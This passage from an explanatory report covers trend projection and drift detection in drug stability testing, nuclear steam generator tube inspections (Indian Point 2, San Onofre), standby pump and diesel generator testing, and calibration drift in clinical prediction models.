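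Many quality-control charts use three standard deviations instead, which cuts the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 370 and the chance of a false alarm per batch to about 10%. But with these wider limits, none of the three tests detects Batch A or Batch B by month 24. False alarms are also more frequent than these figures suggest when the history is short. If a company calculates the limits from only ten earlier batches, the true rate for a by-time-point test is nearly 1 in 50, because ten batches give a poor estimate of the normal spread.

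Each test can raise false alarms for a different reason. A batch that starts unusually low but declines normally can fail the by-time-point test repeatedly. In the slope test, slopes are erratic in the first few months. After three readings, the slope limits in the example are so wide that a batch would have to lose nearly 0.3 points a month, about twice the normal rate, to fall outside them, but a single bad measurement can produce that slope. With a regression band, one odd early reading tilts the line and makes normal later readings look abnormal.

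Laboratories can tolerate a fairly high rate of false alarms if the first response takes little work. Measuring the same sample again is one such response, and it clears up most alarms caused by random measurement error.

### What an out-of-trend result sets off

The investigation usually starts in the laboratory, with the calculation, the instrument and the handling of the sample. The reference standard is also worth checking, because laboratories often measure a drug's potency relative to a stored standard that can itself degrade. If the standard has lost strength, every product measured against it will appear stronger than it is, which may hide a real decline. For this reason, FDA's draft recommends considering tighter limits and trend analysis for the standard.

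If the result is confirmed, investigators examine how the company made and packed the batch and whether related batches show the same result. Under the draft, the company must address a confirmed change in trend through corrective and preventive action within its quality system. A confirmed out-of-limit result in the studies promised at approval also calls for a proposal to the regulator.

The new trend can also show whether to test early. At month 18, a line fitted to Batch A's own readings reaches the limit at month 25, and the line's confidence bound reaches it at month 22. The next scheduled test is at month 24. Because the batch could plausibly reach the limit before then, the company should run an extra test, perhaps at month 20 or 21. If that test confirms the faster loss, the company should withdraw the batch or shorten its shelf life while it still meets the limit.

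For Batch B, the alarm comes too late for any of this, at month 24, about two weeks before the content drops below 95. Only 4.4 months passed between the first departure from the trend and the crossing, less than the six months between tests. Monthly tests from month 18 would have helped only a little, because the extra loss is small compared with the scatter at first. The results would not have left the regression band until month 23, about six weeks before the crossing.

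## Steam generator tubes: projecting wear to the next shutdown

The operator of a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind of nuclear reactor, has to shut the plant down to inspect its steam generator tubes, whereas a drug company that wants an extra reading can take another tablet out of storage. Radioactive water flows from the reactor core into the steam generators, large vessels where it passes through thousands of thin U-shaped tubes. Cleaner water outside the tubes boils, and the steam drives a turbine. Indian Point 2, a plant north of New York City, had 13,040 tubes in its four generators, each about 22 mm across with a wall 1.3 mm thick. If a tube breaks, radioactive water gets into the steam side and can escape into the open air through the safety valves.

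Inspectors look for flaws with eddy current testing. They push a probe through a tube, and a coil in the probe sets up small electric currents in the metal. A crack or thin spot disturbs these currents. Inspectors can't do this while hot coolant is flowing through the tube at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, so they wait for a shutdown, usually the refuelling shutdown every year or two. Between shutdowns, operators can only watch for leaks by measuring how much radioactivity reaches the steam side.

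### One assessment of the past and one of the future

US plants make two assessments when they inspect their tubes. *Steam Generator Integrity Assessment Guidelines* (2006) describes the method. It was published by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry.

In the backward-looking assessment, called condition monitoring, engineers check whether the tubes were strong enough throughout the period that has just ended. A tube should withstand three times the normal pressure difference across its wall, and 1.4 times the difference in the worst accident that the plant's design allows for, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Indian Point 2 Steam Generator Tube Failure Lessons-Learned Report* (Newberry, Donoghue and colleagues, 2000). Engineers can test some of the flawed tubes directly by raising the pressure inside them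 to these levels.

In the operational assessment, engineers project the tubes' condition to the next inspection. That inspection also tests the projection. If a tube fails condition monitoring, the projection was too optimistic.

The projection starts from the measured depth of a flaw, as a percentage of the wall thickness. Suppose the probe shows a flaw 30% of the way through the wall. Flaws of this type deepen by at most 12 percentage points in one operating period, and the probe may understate their depth by up to 10 points. At the next inspection, the flaw could be as deep as

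30 + 12 + 10 = 52%.

If the tube meets the strength requirement until a flaw is 70% deep, it would have 18 percentage points to spare at the next shutdown. The flaw would be 64% deep after two operating periods and 76% deep after three, so the plant could skip one inspection of this tube but not two.

The same sum run backwards gives a repair rule. Any tube with a flaw that measures more than 70 − 12 − 10 = 48% has to come out of service now, usually by plugging both ends. Plants cannot do this indefinitely, because each plugged tube reduces cooling. Indian Point 2 had plugged about 10% of its tubes by 2000, and its safety analysis allowed 25%. Its licence used a simpler rule, which required plugging at 40% and allowed 10 points of growth to stay within a limit of 50%, with no separate allowance for sizing error.

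### Where the numbers come from

Sizing error can be much larger than 10 points. In 2000, inspectors at Indian Point 2 measured one crack's maximum depth at less than 40% of the wall thickness. A crack that shallow should not have leaked under pressure testing, but this one did, and NRC staff concluded that part of it was much deeper than the probe had indicated.

Engineers estimate growth by comparing two inspections, so errors in either one affect the estimate. The plant's owner, Consolidated Edison (Con Edison), reviewed 21 flaws from its 1993 and 1995 inspections. Six had become deeper, seven had not changed, four had become shallower and four had disappeared. Flaws in metal tubes do not shrink or disappear on their own, so at least eight of these results were measurement errors or false alarms. Con Edison estimated the typical change at 3 to 4 points, which was within the probe's margin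 of error, and concluded that there was no appreciable growth. A safer conclusion would have been that any growth was too small for this probe to measure.

EPRI offers two ways to handle sizing error in measured growth rates. Engineers can use the measured rates as they are, which usually exaggerates the fastest growth because some of the apparent growth is sizing error. Alternatively, they can estimate the error separately and remove it, which is more realistic but depends on knowing the error well.

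They can also choose how to combine the uncertainties. The most cautious method is to add the worst growth to the worst sizing error, as in the example. If growth averages 5 points and only rarely reaches 12, the two worst cases are unlikely to occur together in the same tube. Treating growth and sizing error as independent gives a combined allowance of √(7² + 10²), or about 12 points, on top of the average growth, and a projected depth of 47% instead of 52%. Computer simulations can do the same with more realistic distributions. However, a plant may have hundreds of flawed tubes, and an unlikely combination can easily occur in one of them, so the projection has to cover the worst tube, not just a typical one.

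The structural limit also varies, because a long flaw weakens a tube more than a short one of the same depth. Engineers calculate the limit for each kind of flaw from the flaw's shape, the strength of the metal and the pressure the tube must withstand.

The most dangerous flaws are those the inspection missed, because the tubes that contain them can't be identified and plugged. The calculation for these flaws starts from the deepest one that could have escaped detection. If that flaw goes 50% of the way through the tube wall, growth of 12 percentage points takes it to 62%, which is acceptable. If it starts at 60%, it reaches 72%, and the interval between inspections is too long.

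Cracks in the tight bends at the top of the tubes are particularly hard to project. In 1997 the NRC warned plants that such a crack might be more than halfway through the wall when an inspection first detected it. Plants could not measure the depth of these cracks reliably, so they plugged every tube in which they found one. The only cracks left to project were those the inspections had missed, and nobody knew how many there were or how deep they were.

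Engineers can estimate how many cracked tubes an inspection missed from the technique's detection rate. To qualify a technique for use in steam generators, EPRI required it to find more than 80% of the known flaws in a set of test tubes. If an inspection with an 80% detection rate finds eight cracked tubes, there were probably about ten, so about two are still in service. This estimate is only valid if the test tubes resemble the ones in the plant.

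Finally, operators choose an inspection interval short enough that the worst tube stays within its limit, even if the last inspection missed its damage. They usually want to run until the next refuelling. If the projection shows that a tube could exceed its limit before then, they can plug more tubes, schedule an earlier shutdown, or run the reactor in a way that slows the damage.

### Indian Point 2: a deep crack that the inspection missed

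On February 15, 2000, a tube at Indian Point 2 cracked open and began to leak about 570 litres of radioactive water a minute. Operators shut the reactor down safely, and no radioactivity above normal levels was measured outside the site.

The tube had a stress corrosion crack at the top of its U-bend. The steel plates that hold the tubes in place had corroded and deformed, squeezing the legs of the U together. NRC (2000) reported that the tubes near the failed one had moved by 0.46 inches (12 mm), and that 0.1 inches would have been enough to cause abnormal stress in that row.

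Con Edison had inspected the tight bends in June 1997 and found one crack at the top of a U-bend, the first of its kind at the plant. It plugged that tube and restarted the reactor. After the failure, analysts reviewed the 1997 recordings and found signs of cracks in four more tubes, including the one that had failed. The inspection had therefore caught at most 20% of the cracked tubes, far below 80%. The comparison is a little unfair because the analysts in 2000 knew where to look.

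Con Edison's specialists estimated from the old recording that the crack was already 63–71% deep on average in 1997, and 92% at its deepest point. The plant's own rule required plugging a tube at 40%. Con Edison judged that the crack had grown only moderately between 1997 and 2000, and according to Newberry and colleagues, NRC staff also found that growth was not a main cause. So a perfect growth rate would not have helped a projection that left out this crack. Unlike at Richmond, where nobody had measured the piece of pipe that burst, a probe had gone through this tube, but electrical noise hid the crack.

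Experts disagreed about whether an analyst could reasonably have spotted the flaw. Copper deposits on the outside of the tube and its slightly oval shape added to the noise. Con Edison argued that the industry had no standard for acceptable noise in 1997 and no better probe for these bends. The NRC's inspectors replied that the noise was obvious and that Con Edison could have analysed the noisy tubes more carefully or plugged them, especially after finding the first crack. The NRC's argument is stronger, because the forward assessment depends on the deepest flaw that could be hidden, and more noise can hide a deeper flaw. Con Edison should have treated any tube with an unreadable signal as uninspected.

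Newberry and colleagues recommended adding recordings from tubes with known defects to the data, disguised as ordinary recordings, to see how many of the defects analysts catch. This would measure the detection rate under real working conditions, including the fatigue and time pressure that analysts complained of.

Con Edison also told the NRC in 1999 that crack growth must be minimal, since only one crack had appeared in a U-bend in about 23 years. The NRC's research office later rejected this reasoning. The first stress corrosion crack usually means that the incubation phase is over and that more will follow, at first in exponentially growing numbers.

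The plant's long-term forecasts had the same weakness. In 1995 a contractor predicted that no such cracks would appear during the plant's licensed life or, on pessimistic assumptions, that one would appear at the very end. After the 1997 discovery, the contractor raised the forecast to about one per inspection. In 2000 inspectors found seven, in addition to the tube that had failed. A new high-frequency probe accounted for four of the seven, but the three that the older type of probe detected still exceeded the forecast.

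### Would an earlier inspection or a leak alarm have helped?

The inspection was originally due in June 1999, eight months before the failure. Con Edison asked to postpone it by a year, mainly because the reactor had been shut down for about ten months and the tubes had hardly corroded while cold. The NRC agreed. Newberry and colleagues concluded that the extension did not contribute to the failure, because the tube broke before reaching the 24 months of operation that the original schedule allowed.

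This is right as far as wear is concerned, since the crack had not had any extra running time. But they also acknowledged that if the NRC had refused, an inspection would have taken place before the tube failed. Con Edison might well have missed the crack in that inspection too, if it had used the same probe and tolerated as much noise.

Leak monitoring gave a faint warning. In the two weeks before the failure, leakage in the affected generator rose from about 4 litres a day to a little under 15, against a licence limit of about 1,600. A straight-line projection of that rise would have reached the limit after more than five years, but a few hours or days later the tube was leaking more than a third of the daily limit every minute.

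After the accident, Con Edison lowered its shutdown limit for leakage from about 570 litres a day to 114. The new limit was still more than seven times the highest reading before the failure. A rule based on the rate of increase might have worked better, although readings this small also fluctuate for harmless reasons. Con Edison eventually decided to replace all four steam generators before restarting the plant.

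### San Onofre 3: new tubes with no record

San Onofre 3, a nuclear reactor in southern California, restarted on February 18, 2011 with new steam generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. On January 31, 2012, one of the generators' tubes leaked, before the tubes' first scheduled inspection in service. In March, eight tubes failed pressure tests. The estimated radiation dose to the public from the leak was less than a millionth of the yearly limit.

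NRC (2012) traced the damage to tubes vibrating so much that they rubbed against each other. The cause was fluid-elastic instability, which occurs when steam and water flow past flexible tubes above a critical speed. The flow then adds energy to the vibration faster than friction removes it, so the vibration grows. Because of errors in the computer modelling, the generators had too little margin against this instability, and the bars meant to steady the tubes did not press on them firmly enough.

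Operators couldn't calculate a wear rate because they had only a baseline reading from before the generators entered service, and a rate requires at least two readings. Plants with little data of their own can use growth rates from other plants, but the default rates in EPRI's 2006 guidelines were for stress corrosion cracking, not wear. Old growth rates don't apply to a new degradation mechanism, much as past AI models might be a poor guide to how fast capability will rise under a new training method.

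An early first inspection could have helped even without a trend. A tube that wears through in about 11 months loses nearly 9 points of its wall a month on average. At that rate, an inspection after five months would have found it about 44% worn, with three months left before the 70% limit in the earlier example. This assumes the wear began on the first day, and the same inspection would have found nothing if it began halfway through the 11 months.

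### Five months at 70% power

San Onofre 2 had similar Mitsubishi generators and was already shut down for refuelling when Unit 3 leaked. It had run for 21 months with much less damage, possibly because Mitsubishi had made the parts differently, which may have left larger gaps around the tubes in Unit 3. But the steam conditions were the same in both units, and the NRC considered Unit 2 susceptible to the same wear.

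The plant's main owner, Southern California Edison (SCE), wanted to restart it. SCE had plugged six tubes with more than 35% wear and about 500 others as a precaution, according to World Nuclear News' *Restart plan revealed for SONGS*. In October 2012, SCE's letter to the NRC, *Actions to Address Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, proposed running the reactor at 70% power for five months, then shutting down and inspecting every tube.

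In slides on the plan, Southern California Edison (2012) called five months "significantly shorter than analysis allows". AREVA, Intertek and Westinghouse had each made a separate operational assessment of the tube-to-tube wear. SCE also pointed out that all but two of Unit 2's nearly 20,000 tubes had effective support for the whole 21 months.

But one inspection cannot show when the wear started. Suppose a tube is 15% worn after 21 months. The table is based on the earlier 10-point allowance for sizing error, the 70% limit, and the assumption that wear continues at the same rate.

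| When the wear began | Points lost per month | Projected depth after five more months | Time until the projection reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, 21 months ago | 0.7 | 29% | 63 months |
| 10 months ago | 1.5 | 33% | 30 months |
| 3 months ago | 5 | 50% | 9 months |

Five months is short enough in all three cases, but a normal operating period of nearly two years would be too long in the third. SCE's interval therefore looks fairly cautious for tubes that were already wearing.

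The inspection offers less protection against a repeat of the Unit 3 failure, in which many tubes might suddenly become unstable. The leaking tube there wore through in at most 11 months. If it took only five months, a similar tube in Unit 2 could wear through before the inspection. So the plan relied mostly on the lower power level to prevent the instability.

SCE had a reasonable argument for this. At 70% power, the steam would be slower and wetter, and Power Magazine quoted the company as saying that other plants had run successfully under such conditions for many years. This argument is about the cause of the wear and doesn't require a trend, but it does require a correct calculation of the flow around the tubes, which had gone wrong in the original design. Having three assessments reduced the risk of a mistake by one company, but all three relied on a single in-service inspection of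 Unit 2.

In 2013, SCE answered questions from the NRC with a further assessment, which concluded that the unit could run at full power for 11 months with its tubes intact, according to Power Magazine's *New SONGS Evaluation Concludes Unit 2 Can Be Operated at 100% Power*. SCE presented this as support for its more cautious plan to run the unit for five months at lower power.

A critic named Large drew the opposite conclusion from the same analysis. He told KPBS, a San Diego broadcaster, that if the analysis was correct, the generators had only about a year left at full power, or 16 months at 70%. He doubted that anyone could repair them after that, because the damage was deep inside the tube bundle. He also said there were "enormous uncertainties" in predicting the wear.

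Sixteen months is almost exactly 11 divided by 0.7, the result of assuming that wear is proportional to the reactor's output. If SCE was right that lower power would stop the vibration, the tubes should have lasted much longer. Large's stronger point was about the uncertainty, which the five-month inspection was supposed to reduce. It would have given SCE a second in-service reading, and its first at the lower power.

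One opponent, the environmental group Friends of the Earth, also looked beyond the first five months, noting that SCE planned to run the unit intermittently, so the whole operating cycle could last 22 to 24 months. On the other side, *Don't blame NRC uncertainty for San Onofre retirement*, an opinion piece published by the American Nuclear Society, complained that nobody in charge seemed to have compared the tiny consequences of a tube leak with the harm from the power plants that would run in San Onofre's place. That is a fair objection to treating any leak as intolerable, but the NRC was mainly concerned that weakened tubes could rupture, possibly several at once in an accident.

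The NRC never decided whether the projection justified the interval. It had said in October 2012 that its review would take months, and SCE applied for a related licence amendment in April 2013. On June 7, 2013, SCE announced that it would retire both reactors. The agency then ended its review of the restart plan (NRC, 2013). Unit 2 never ran again, so nobody found out how much its tubes would have worn in five months at 70% power.

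## Standby pumps and diesel generators: when a poor result means testing more often

A steam generator wears while it runs, but much of a nuclear plant's emergency equipment is normally switched off. Operators learn the condition of a standby pump or an emergency diesel generator almost entirely from periodic tests. A pump test produces a measurement, so operators can track the margin. A diesel generator either starts and takes its load or fails to, so operators can only count failures.

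### Alert and action ranges for pumps

US nuclear plants test their safety pumps under a code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). NRC's *Guidelines for Inservice Testing at Nuclear Power Plants* explains how to apply it. A standby pump gets a simple test every three months and a comprehensive one, with more accurate pressure gauges, every two years. Operators first record reference values while they know the pump is working well. In later tests, they set the flow to its reference value and measure the pressure, or set the pressure and measure the flow.

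If a result falls in the alert range, the plant doubles the frequency of testing until it has found the cause and corrected it. A two-yearly test becomes yearly. If the result falls in the action range, the pump is out of service until the plant has fixed the problem. Greene and Casada (1995), in *Detection of Pump Degradation*, give the limits from the code's 1994 addenda. These are the ones for a standby centrifugal pump running at 600 revolutions a minute or more:

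| Test | Alert range | Action range |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly: pressure or flow | None | Below 90% or above 110% of reference |
| Two-yearly: pressure | 90–93% of reference | Below 90% or above 103% |
| Two-yearly: flow | 90–94% of reference | Below 90% or above 103% |
| Two-yearly: vibration | Above 2.5 times reference or 8.3 mm/s | Above 6 times reference or 17.8 mm/s |

Later NRC documents repeat the vibration limits and the 90% limit for quarterly tests. Pumps do not improve with wear, so a pressure or flow reading above the upper limit probably means that something is wrong with the gauge or the test.

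The quarterly test of a standby pump has no alert range and does not include a vibration reading. If a bearing starts to wear just after a comprehensive test, the code may not require another vibration reading for two years. Doubling the test frequency halves that wait, but this happens only after a reading has reached the alert range.

The 90% limit is also generic, and a particular plant may need a higher one. In an example from the NRC guide, a pump has a reference pressure of 550 psi. The code would accept 495 psi, but the plant's safety analysis requires 500, so the plant has to use 500. Even then, a gauge that reads 2% too high would show 500 psi when the true pressure was about 490.

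After a repair, the plant must confirm the old reference value or set a new one. Setting a new one is sensible if the repair changed the pump, but it can hide a long decline, because only the limit from the safety analysis stays fixed. If the new reference is 95% of the original, the action range starts at 90% of the new reference, which is 85.5% of the original performance.

### A fixed alert level or a projected crossing

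Suppose a pump produces 99% of its reference pressure in one comprehensive test and 94% in the next, two years later. The second reading is above the alert level of 93%, so the code requires no action. But the pump is losing 2.5 points a year, and at that rate it will reach its 90% limit in 1.6 years, or about 19 months. The next comprehensive test is 24 months away. Projecting the decline forward would trigger an extra test before then, which the fixed alert level does not. The quarterly tests would probably catch the pump soon after it crossed 90%, but would give no warning before that.

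Gauge error makes the projection imprecise. A gauge for the comprehensive test is allowed to be wrong by up to 0.5% of its full scale, and the full scale can be three times the reference value, so each reading could be off by 1.5% of the reference value. If the two readings had the largest allowed errors in opposite directions, the crossing could come anywhere from seven months to five and a half years out. The range is narrower if the plant uses the same gauge both times, because a constant error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. Quarterly tests permit four times as much error, up to 6% of the reference value, which is more than half the distance from the reference value to the limit.

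In *The Evolution of Pump Inservice Testing*, Ruggiero writes that one purpose of the code is to detect decline before a pump breaks. Ruggiero, a past vice chair of the ASME committee responsible for the code, describes its criteria as mostly "go/no go". The comprehensive and quarterly tests also have different acceptance bands, so engineers at some plants could not add the comprehensive results to the quarterly trend. Ruggiero says that a trend needs at least three points. Comprehensive tests are done once every two years, so it takes four years to get from the first point to the third.

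The NRC guide calls for trending that can detect degradation as early as possible, and recommends correcting for small differences in how operators set up each test. If the flow is slightly above its reference value one quarter and slightly below it the next, the pressure will change even though the pump has not. Engineers can remove much of this scatter because they know how pressure depends on flow.

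The value of a trend is clearer in vibration readings. Some pumps run so smoothly that 2.5 times their reference value is still a tiny vibration, so the ordinary rule would trigger needless repairs. The NRC has allowed plants to use a reference value of 1.3 mm/s for such pumps, even if the true value is lower. At one plant, the vibration of a very smooth pump rose over three successive tests but stayed below the relaxed limit. The plant investigated and found a worn bearing that needed replacing. The rise alone was weak evidence, since three random readings will be in rising order one time in six. At another plant, a bearing failed while readings from the required tests were still below the alert level. The plant detected the failure through more detailed vibration monitoring that it was doing for maintenance.

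Greene and Casada report several pump failures that, as in this second case, measurements of overall vibration did not detect early. They recommend analysing the vibration by frequency, because a worn bearing and a misaligned shaft produce different patterns.

A fixed level can also raise an alert that never clears. The emergency coolant pump at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts had vibrated above the code's limits since it was new, according to the NRC's *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Plant* (2014). Pressure pulses from a smaller booster pump matched the natural frequencies of the connecting pipe and the main pump's pedestal. The plant's owner found no sign of wear and proposed higher limits, with vibration checks every year instead of every two years, and the NRC agreed. The pump would still normally be in the alert range, so the checks would typically double again to twice a year.

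The owner also proposed removing the booster pump's contribution from the readings. The squares of vibrations at different frequencies add, so if the total is 20 mm/s and the booster accounts for 16, the rest is √(20² − 16²) = 12 mm/s. If wear then raises the 12 to 15, a 25% increase, the total rises only to 21.9, or about 10%. The corrected reading therefore shows the pump's decline much sooner than the reading the code requires.

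### Counting failures of diesel generators

Emergency diesel generators supply power to a nuclear plant's safety systems if the outside supply fails. Plants typically aim for each generator to start and run on at least 95% or 97.5% of demands, depending on what their safety analysis assumes. A generator that fails one test in 20 and one that fails one in 10 both pass most of their tests, and no reading moves gradually towards a limit.

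*On Monitoring Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability* (Martz, Abramson and colleagues, 1993) describes a set of triggers based on failure counts that the NRC proposed in 1992. Three failures in the last 20 demands, counted for one generator or across all those serving a reactor, would be an early warning. Four failures in the last 25 demands on one generator would mark it as a problem. After repairing it, the plant would have to run extra tests until the generator passed seven in a row. For the 95% reliability target, the strongest evidence of decline would be both 5 failures in the last 50 demands and 8 in the last 100, counted across all the reactor's generators. For the 97.5% target, it would be both 4 in 50 and 5 in 100.

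The binomial distribution gives the chance that a generator of known reliability will trip each trigger. The table includes two alternatives to the 3-in-20 rule for comparison. The last row assumes that all the generators are equally reliable.

| Trigger | True reliability 95% | True reliability 90% | True reliability 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in 20 | 26% | 61% | 93% |
| 3 failures in 20 | 7.5% | 32% | 79% |
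| 4 failures in 20 | 1.6% | 13% | 59% |
| 5 in 50 and 8 in 100 | 6% | 54% | 98% |

A generator that just meets the 95% target will have three or more failures in 20 tests, enough to trigger more frequent testing, in about one window out of 13. A generator that fails twice as often would not reach that trigger in about two windows out of three. Lowering the threshold to two failures would catch most generators with that higher failure rate, but it would also flag a quarter of the windows for acceptable generators. Raising it to four would nearly eliminate false alarms but miss almost everything except a severe decline.

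As in stability testing, the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated checks. Ten years of monthly tests contain six separate windows of 20 tests, and a generator with a true reliability of 95% has a 38% chance of tripping the trigger in at least one of them. Counting overlapping windows would raise that chance.

Only more tests can improve both error rates at once, as the last row of the table shows. But two generators tested monthly take more than four years to produce 100 results. To detect a fall from 95% to 90% four times out of five, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, a plant would need about 150 tests, or 12 years of monthly tests on one generator. Testing twice as often would halve the wait, but the plant would still need the same number of tests. The same arithmetic determines how small a change in an AI model's daily pass rate can be detected, although a model can attempt many tasks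 a day.

The seven tests after a repair are weak evidence for the same reason. If the repair did nothing and the generator's reliability is still 80%, the generator has a 21% chance of passing all seven. A generator with 95% reliability has a 30% chance of failing at least one.

### Cumulative sums and sequential tests

A fixed window gives a failure 19 tests ago the same weight as one last month, then drops it two tests later. It also counts old successes, so if a generator with a perfect record suddenly becomes unreliable, the window still contains mostly passes for many months.

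Cumulative-sum monitoring, or CUSUM, deals with this by keeping a running score that cannot go below zero. After each test,

new score = max(0, old score + x − k),

where x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The allowance k lies between the acceptable failure rate and the one the plant wants to detect. For rates of 5% and 20%, a suitable k is 0.11, so a failure adds 0.89 and a pass subtracts 0.11. With an alarm at 1.6, failures in months 3, 9 and 14 would produce these scores:

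| Month | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Failure | 0.89 |
| 8 | Fifth pass in a row | 0.34 |
| 9 | Failure | 1.23 |
| 13 | Fourth pass in a row | 0.79 |
| 14 | Failure | 1.68 (alarm) |

The 4-in-25 trigger would still require a fourth failure. A long series of passes before month 3 would not change the score, because it would have been at zero anyway.

The choice of k determines which declines the score can detect. At a failure rate of 20%, the score rises by an average of 0.09 per test. At 10%, it tends to fall by 0.01, so an alarm depends on a chance cluster of failures. A plant that wanted to detect a drop to 90% reliability would need a k of about 0.07 and a new alarm level.

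The closely related sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how likely the results are under two assumptions, for example that the generator's reliability is 80% and that it is 95%. A failure is four times as likely under the first assumption (0.20 / 0.05), and a pass is 0.84 times as likely (0.80 / 0.95). The operator multiplies these ratios as results come in. In the version that Martz and colleagues designed to replace the 4-in-25 trigger, a product of 12.4 or more raises the alarm, and a product of 0.4 or less restarts the calculation.

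Two failures in a row give a product of 16, which triggers an alarm, and six passes in a row give 0.36, which triggers a restart. Operators would not need to multiply, because a printed table would list the conditions for an alarm: two failures in the first three tests since the last restart, three in the first 12, or four in the first 21.

### Comparing the triggers by simulation

Martz and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the NRC compared the two kinds of trigger in an NRC-funded simulation. The simulated reactor had two generators, each tested monthly. The generators began with a reliability of 95%, 97.5% or 99% and built up 100 months of history. At a chosen month, usually the 20th, one or both became less reliable, either at once or gradually over 3 to 18 months. The researchers ran each case 10,000 times and recorded how long each trigger took to respond.

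To make the comparison fair, they tuned the sequential triggers to raise about as many false alarms as the fixed ones when both generators were exactly at the target. The sequential version of the problem-generator trigger then detected a fall from 95% to 80% sooner than the fixed version. It was also quicker when the generators started at 99%, about the industry average, and this held for both sudden and gradual declines.

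Suppose a generator with a clean record drops to 80% reliability just after the sequential count has restarted. Within 12 monthly tests, the 4-in-25 trigger has a 21% chance of responding and the sequential trigger has a 47% chance, so even the sequential trigger is more likely than not to miss the problem for a full year.

However, Martz and colleagues found that the sequential trigger raised significantly more false alarms than the fixed one for good generators, whose reliability started at 99%. The old successes that slow the fixed trigger down also make it less likely that two chance failures will set it off. The extra false alarms matter little for a single plant, because at 99% the sequential trigger would raise a false alarm on one generator only about once in a thousand years of monthly tests. Across 200 such generators, it would raise one every five or six years.

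How much to trust an alarm also depends on how often generators deteriorate. Martz and colleagues calculated the probability that a sequential alarm in month 2 is real, for generators whose reliability starts at 99% and may drop to 80%. If the chance of a drop is 1% a month, that probability is 67%. The same formula gives only about 16% if the monthly chance is 0.1%, and 2% if it is 0.01%. Early in the record, an alarm from the sequential trigger was more likely to be real than one from the fixed trigger, but later the order reversed. One likely reason is that the fixed trigger always needs four failures, while the sequential one can respond to two.

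## Clinical prediction models: a fixed model in a changing hospital

Hospitals use prediction models to estimate risks such as a patient's chance of dying within 30 days of an operation. As with a diesel generator, each case has one of two outcomes, so a single result doesn't show how close it came to the other. But a national hospital system has many thousands of cases a year, enough to measure fairly small changes in how often the model is wrong. The model is a fixed formula, so it becomes less accurate as the hospital changes.

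### Calibration can decay while ranking holds

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates. For example, about one in ten of the patients it puts at 10% risk should have the event. Ranking accuracy is a separate property, usually measured by the c-statistic, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the event than to a random patient who does not, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

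Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients a year into three groups:

| Patients | Predicted risk | Events in year 1 | Events in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 12 | 6 |
| 300 | 10% | 30 | 15 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 15 |

In year 1 the model predicts 72 events and 72 occur. By year 6 better care has halved the risk in every group, so only 36 occur, but the model still predicts 72. The c-statistic falls only from 0.78 to 0.77, because the model still ranks the groups in the right order. If the hospital gives a preventive drug with side effects to everyone whose predicted risk is above 8%, the middle group will keep getting it even though its true risk is now 5%.

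EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated that risk between 2001 and 2011. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% over that period while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, which may explain the rising predictions, but surgery and aftercare had improved. The c-statistic, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

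EuroSCORE's predicted deaths therefore rose from 1.4 to 2.7 times the observed number. If the ratio rose steadily, it would have crossed a limit of two about halfway through the decade. A hospital could have projected the crossing by plotting this ratio every year, but not by plotting the c-statistic, which had no trend to project.

### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues compared how the performance of different kinds of models changes over time. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals to build seven models that predict sudden kidney damage during a hospital stay, then tested each one on the next nine years of admissions. Some of the models were regressions, which add up weighted risk factors. The machine learning models included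 a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a neural network.

The models' c-statistics stayed at roughly 0.75, but the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all seven models predicted too many cases. The excess grew over time for the regression models and stayed small and stable for the machine learning models. This growth was closely linked to the falling injury rate, and the differences between model types coincided with changes in how strongly each risk factor was associated with injury.

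Machine learning did not always have an advantage. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis on the same project, also modelled death within 30 days of admission, and for that outcome a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest.

The crossing-time formula suits a decline this slow. The injury rate fell by about 0.17 percentage points a year. If a model's average prediction stayed at 7.7%, it would be 15% too high after about six years, when the true rate reached 6.7%. But Davis and colleagues warned against relying only on updating models once or twice a year, because performance could also drift rapidly between updates.

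### A detector with an adaptive window

The Vanderbilt University group later built a detector for such periods, described in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025). The detector starts from a calibration curve, which converts each predicted risk into the rate at which patients with that prediction actually have the event. Whenever an outcome becomes known, the software shifts the curve slightly towards it, so the curve mostly reflects recent patients. If the model predicts a 10% risk and the curve gives 7%, the calibration error is 3 percentage points.

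The detector then tests whether these errors have grown, using Adwin (adaptive windowing), a method Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. Adwin keeps a window of recent errors, splits it at different points into an older and a newer part, and compares their averages. If the difference at some split is too large to attribute to chance, Adwin signals a change and discards everything before that split.

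Suppose a hospital scores 60 patients a month. The average error is 1 point for ten months and 2 points from month 11. Individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between two averages is 2 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients before and after the cut. At the end of month 12, three of the possible cuts give:

| Cut after | Average before | Average after | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
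|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Month 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Month 11 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

An alarm set at 4 standard errors, to allow for the many cuts tested, goes off now. The difference is largest for the cut at month 10, which is when the change happened. When the test was run a month earlier, the same cut had only 60 patients after it and the difference was 3.7 standard errors, too small to set off the alarm.

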